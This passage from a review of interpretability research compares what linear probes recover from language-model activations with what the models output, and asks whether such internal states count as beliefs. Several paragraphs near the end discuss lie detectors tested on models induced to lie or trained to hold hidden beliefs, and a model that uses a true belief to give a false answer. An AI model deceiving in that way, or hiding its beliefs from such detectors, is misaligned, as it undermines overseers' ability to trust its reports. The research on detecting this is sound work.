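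| Number to add, in small transformers | Mixed states give intermediate results | Strong: the network adds the new amount to the next number | Larger models may do it differently |
| Concept matching a description | Restoring a subspace recovers most of the lost performance | Limited: differences between concepts carry over to other prompts | The state may already contain the answer word |
| Rules and bindings | Swapping average states changes nearly every answer after diverse training | Strong: the same edit selects different words in different prompts | The state may record which word to choose, rather than the rule |
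| Sub-answers in written arithmetic | Patches in the written reasoning change later numbers | Weak: only the other problem's answer counts as a success | The probes may have missed earlier sub-answers |

The evidence for a specific role is strongest in small networks trained on artificial tasks, partly because researchers can work out every consequence of an edit there. If an edit changes a disc's color in Othello, the rules determine which moves are legal. Nobody can list everything that should follow when an edit changes a language model's internal state from England to Switzerland. An experiment can check the capital, and perhaps the telephone code and the currency, but the edited state could pass these tests and still fail to support other conclusions that anyone who knew the country would draw.

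## When the internal state supports a different answer from the output

In most of the cases above, editing an intermediate conclusion changed the output to match. But a probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. People often describe such a model as knowing more than it says, which may be true. Another possibility is that the probe, because it was trained on correct answers, learned to compute answers that the model never computes.

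We can measure the disagreement on a set of items:

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the output

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the output's accuracy equals the share of items where only the probe is right, minus the share where only the output is right. If the probe is right on 97% of items and the output on 50%, then the probe alone is right on 47–50% of them. A gap of zero doesn't imply agreement, since the probe and the output could be right on different items.

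Two altered copies of the small four-input network show that the same gap between probe and output accuracy can arise in different ways. The miswired copy, whose last two output weights are +0.99 instead of −0.99, outputs "different" whenever at least one pair differs, which is correct for twelve of the sixteen inputs. A linear probe on layer 2 is correct for all sixteen, a gap of 25 percentage points, because the first two units there add up to |a − b|.

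The one-pair copy outputs "different" whenever a is 1, which is right on eight of the sixteen inputs. A linear probe on a and b can get twelve right by predicting "different" unless both are 0. The gap is again 25 points, even though this copy has no units that compare a with b. A probe with a hidden layer could make the comparison itself and get all sixteen right, which would double the gap to 50 points without any change to the network.

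### Causal questions with surprising answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports gaps of about 50 points on questions from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark. Each question comes with a short story. In 80 of the questions, the story contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer.

They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using only stories that agree with common sense. Then they froze the probe and applied it to the surprising stories. Each question had a partner that reversed the causal direction, asking whether e causes c instead of whether c causes e, and the probe had to give opposite answers to the two questions.

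| Model | Probe | Output | Gap (points) | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 61.9 | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 51.9 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 52.5 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 49.4 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 46.9 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 50.6 | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0 | 92.5% |
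| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 49.4 | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 50.0 | 100% |

The last column comes from a separate check of the same models.

The controls did much worse than the probe. Random directions reached 55–66%, and probes trained on random labels reached 64–69% on average. Applying the model's own output weights directly to the intermediate activations gave 50–58%, so the answer couldn't simply be read off with those weights at that depth. Ding and Zhang also built a "sham" direction from stories about made-up things, which they used as a control when they edited activations.

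They interpret the wrong answers as a return to common sense, but the results don't fit that interpretation well. A model that followed common sense would get nearly every question in this set wrong, whereas these models got about half wrong. The correct answer is "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, and two of the models answered "yes" to all of them. Most of the others also heavily favored one answer. These models may tend to answer "yes" (or, for the 32B model, "no") for reasons that have little to do with smoking or cancer.

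The probe's accuracy is also open to doubt. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels were partly confounded with the form of the question, so the probe may partly detect which way round the question is asked. They also seem to have scored the probe on both questions of each pair but the output on only one, since the probe's 99.4% matches 159 out of 160 and no score out of 80 rounds to 99.4%.

They therefore put more weight on a controlled set of questions, with stories that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe for Qwen 14B and the model's output were both always right, so there was no gap between them. When they left two of the six groups of questions out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the output was still always right. This negative gap reflects the probe's failure to generalize rather than missing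 information in the model, and a positive gap can likewise reflect the probe more than the model.

Ding and Zhang also tested whether Qwen 7B uses the direction. Deleting it at the last layer removed 96% of the difference between the output probabilities for paired questions. Deleting the sham direction removed 32%, and deleting a random one removed almost nothing. But they had computed the tested direction as the main way in which paired activations differ, so deleting it just before the output was almost bound to make the outputs alike.

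The output's numbers can also change without changing the answer. When one pair differs in the miswired copy, deleting |a − b| lowers y from 1.99 to 0.99, but the answer is still "different". Similarly, moving Qwen's activation along the direction had no reliable effect on its accuracy.

Replacing the whole activation with one from a question that Qwen had answered correctly corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, compared with 31% for a random replacement. But at the last layer, the next word depends only on this activation, so the model gives the other question's answer.

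### A value that the model read and didn't report

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler failure they call procedural hallucination, in which the model gives a wrong answer even though the prompt unambiguously determines the right one. A typical prompt states that KEY1 is "apple", continues with filler text, states that KEY2 is "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" a dozen times to make the task harder. There are about 50 possible words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

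With a filler length of 256 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 20% of trials correctly. In about 64% of its errors, it named a wrong word from the list. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance, while a probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8.3% of the time. Doubling the filler reduced the final-layer figure to 39.0%. The figure was lower still (35.4% and 12.4%) when the value of a single key changed several times in the prompt and the model had to give the first value.

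Karim and colleagues selected only trials on which the output was wrong, so the gap between the probe's accuracy and the output's accuracy equals the probe's accuracy and can't be negative. The gap would be more informative if it were measured over all trials.

They also define a general measure, routing efficiency:

efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the right word, Y is the model's choice from the list, and H is the final activation. Y depends only on H, so it can't carry more information about V than H does, and the ratio can't exceed 1. If a probe's predictions carry more information about V than Y does, the ratio must be below 1. The argument is sound, but it shows less than the phrase "present but not used" suggests. The model uses the final activation to score every word, then chooses the highest-scoring one and discards the other scores, even though the right word may often have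 come a close second.

Karim and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards recent words, which late MLP layers make worse. They compared runs on random filler, where the model tends to succeed, with runs on filler full of "banana". In each of three models, copying the output of the best late attention layer from the successful run into the "banana" run restored 18–36% of the lost preference for the right word. Copying the output of some late MLP layers instead reduced the preference further, by up to 20% of the lost amount.

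They conclude that the late MLP layers corrupt the answer. But if that caused the failure, MLP outputs from a successful run should have helped, and they didn't. Late MLP layers may instead lower the score of whichever word currently scores highest, much like the neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task when the value is nearby. But this remedy supplies the value again instead of recovering it from the activation where it went unused. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that insert an irrelevant or wrong statement in the same format, but they report no results for these controls.

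### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't produce

In the binding task, the answer is in the prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also have hidden knowledge of facts from training, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They compare rankings of candidate answers instead of accuracies:

K = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

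A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher K than any score computed from its output probabilities. To test for this, researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question to about 1,700 questions from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked.

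One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the probability of generating them, in five when Gemma was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

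Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is better evidence of knowledge than the other two studies provide, because the probe is unlikely to have supplied the facts itself. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions, so it couldn't have learned who makes the B58. It may still have learned general signs that an answer is right, such as how familiar the combination is to the model. The probe also read activations from after the model had processed a candidate answer, so the result shows that the model can recognize the right answer when given it, but doesn't show that the answer was present before the model began to write.

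### Why the probe and the output disagree

The information may be in the activation without affecting the answer. If the model errs because later layers give this information too little weight, strengthening it should correct some of the errors. Ding and Zhang strengthened their direction and found no reliable effect, but they tested only 80 questions, too few to rule out a small one. Karim and colleagues patched layers and heads, but not the direction their probe found.

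The probe may also perform a computation that the model never does, as it would in the one-pair copy. Useful comparisons include a probe given only the prompt and a probe on an untrained copy of the model. Matched pairs can also help, but only if they match in the right respect. Sion proves that if two cases have different correct answers, a method that uses only what they have in common can be right on at most half of them. Ding and Zhang's pairs differ in the direction of the question, which a probe for the form of the question would detect. Sion also warns that a probe that tends to give opposite answers within a pair can get both right by luck up to half the time, rather than a quarter.

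A third possibility is that the model holds conflicting states. After reading about KEY1 and KEY2, it may represent both "apple" and "banana" as candidates, and a second probe might recover "banana" just as well. Saying that the model knew the answer was "apple" would then mean choosing the state we prefer. Some evidence of such competition comes from a small Gemma model, in which removing one attention head strengthened the preference for the right word and removing another weakened it. A better test would be to find the state that carries the wrong word, remove it, and check whether the model then outputs the right one.

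Finally, the answer format may keep the model from giving the right answer. Qwen 7B was right on 26% of the surprising stories when asked whether c causes e, 71% when it chose an arrow, and 99% when it chose between two lettered options, c → e and e → c. The correct direction appears to have always been option A, so the test should be repeated with the options shuffled. However, a general preference for A can't fully explain the result, because accuracy on a lettered version of the yes/no question stayed below 40% even though A was correct there too.

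Success in a new format doesn't prove that the old format kept the model from giving an answer it already had, since seeing both directions might prompt a comparison that the yes/no question doesn't. Probing the model's activations for the story would help distinguish these explanations. A language model processes text from left to right, so those activations are the same whatever question follows.

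### Whether such a state is a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, all of which can be met to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things that the model should have learned. Otherwise it could not help explain the model's success.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and survives rephrasing. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
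- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of examples. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The original training statements contained no negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even when the probes had also been trained on other negated sentences.

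Consistency alone doesn't identify truth. Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal representations for a direction that gives consistent answers to a statement and its opposite, but a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe could pass much the same test. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method also failed on negated sentences.

Later results are mixed. Marks and Tegmark found directions that affected whether a model called a statement true or false, which is evidence that the model uses them. But the directions seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is evidence against the model representing truth the same way across statements. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better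 on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

Role-play causes similar problems for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. A likely reason is that truth was correlated with other concepts in the probes' training data.

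The internal states that support a different answer from the output only partly meet the four conditions. Ding and Zhang's probe is accurate, but it often fails when questions are rephrased, and coherence requires it to keep working. When trained on one phrasing, it averaged only 67% accuracy on four others. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether models use what their probe detects, or whether the models also know related facts.

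Use is the hardest condition to meet when the output is wrong, but a model can still use an internal state that disagrees with its output, just as a liar relies on a true belief to choose a false answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest speaker, though the two behave differently. One possible test is to reverse the state. Reversing a liar's belief should change the lie, whereas reversing a state that the model ignores should change nothing. Ding and Zhang's attempts to move the activation along their direction look more like reversing an ignored state.

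In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we should interpret AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, as we do people. These attitudes include beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, such as the belief that it is hot outside. The central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

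Thought logging would have to record a model's attitude toward a proposition, which a truth probe does not identify. Suppose a probe shows that a model represents smoking as preventing lung cancer. The model might believe this, represent only that a story says so, or attribute the claim to a character it is playing. We should expect the model to behave differently in each case, even though the proposition is the same. To identify the attitude, we would need to know how the state affects the output in different circumstances, so thought logging would need interventions as well as probes.

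### Predicting and correcting the output

A probe trained on correct answers can predict a model's own answers poorly. For the surprising stories, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes" 92.5% of the time, so always predicting "yes" would work far better than using a probe that always identifies the correct answer. Researchers who want to predict outputs should train the probe on the model's answers, including its mistakes.

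Editing the internal state towards the truth should improve the output when a model misrepresents something, but here the state is already right. In the miswired copy, both comparison units are correctly 0 when both pairs differ. To get the answer "same" by editing these units, we would have to push their sum to −1.98 or below, but ReLU units cannot output negative values. The proper repair would be to change the signs of the two faulty output weights. Basu and others (2026), whom Ding and Zhang cite for a similar gap in clinical triage, also concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors despite nearly perfect internal representations.

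An easier method is to bypass the output and use the probe to choose among candidate answers. When Gekhman and colleagues did this with 1,000 sampled answers per question, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The improvement was modest for so many samples, and the method also required a probe trained on similar questions with known answers.
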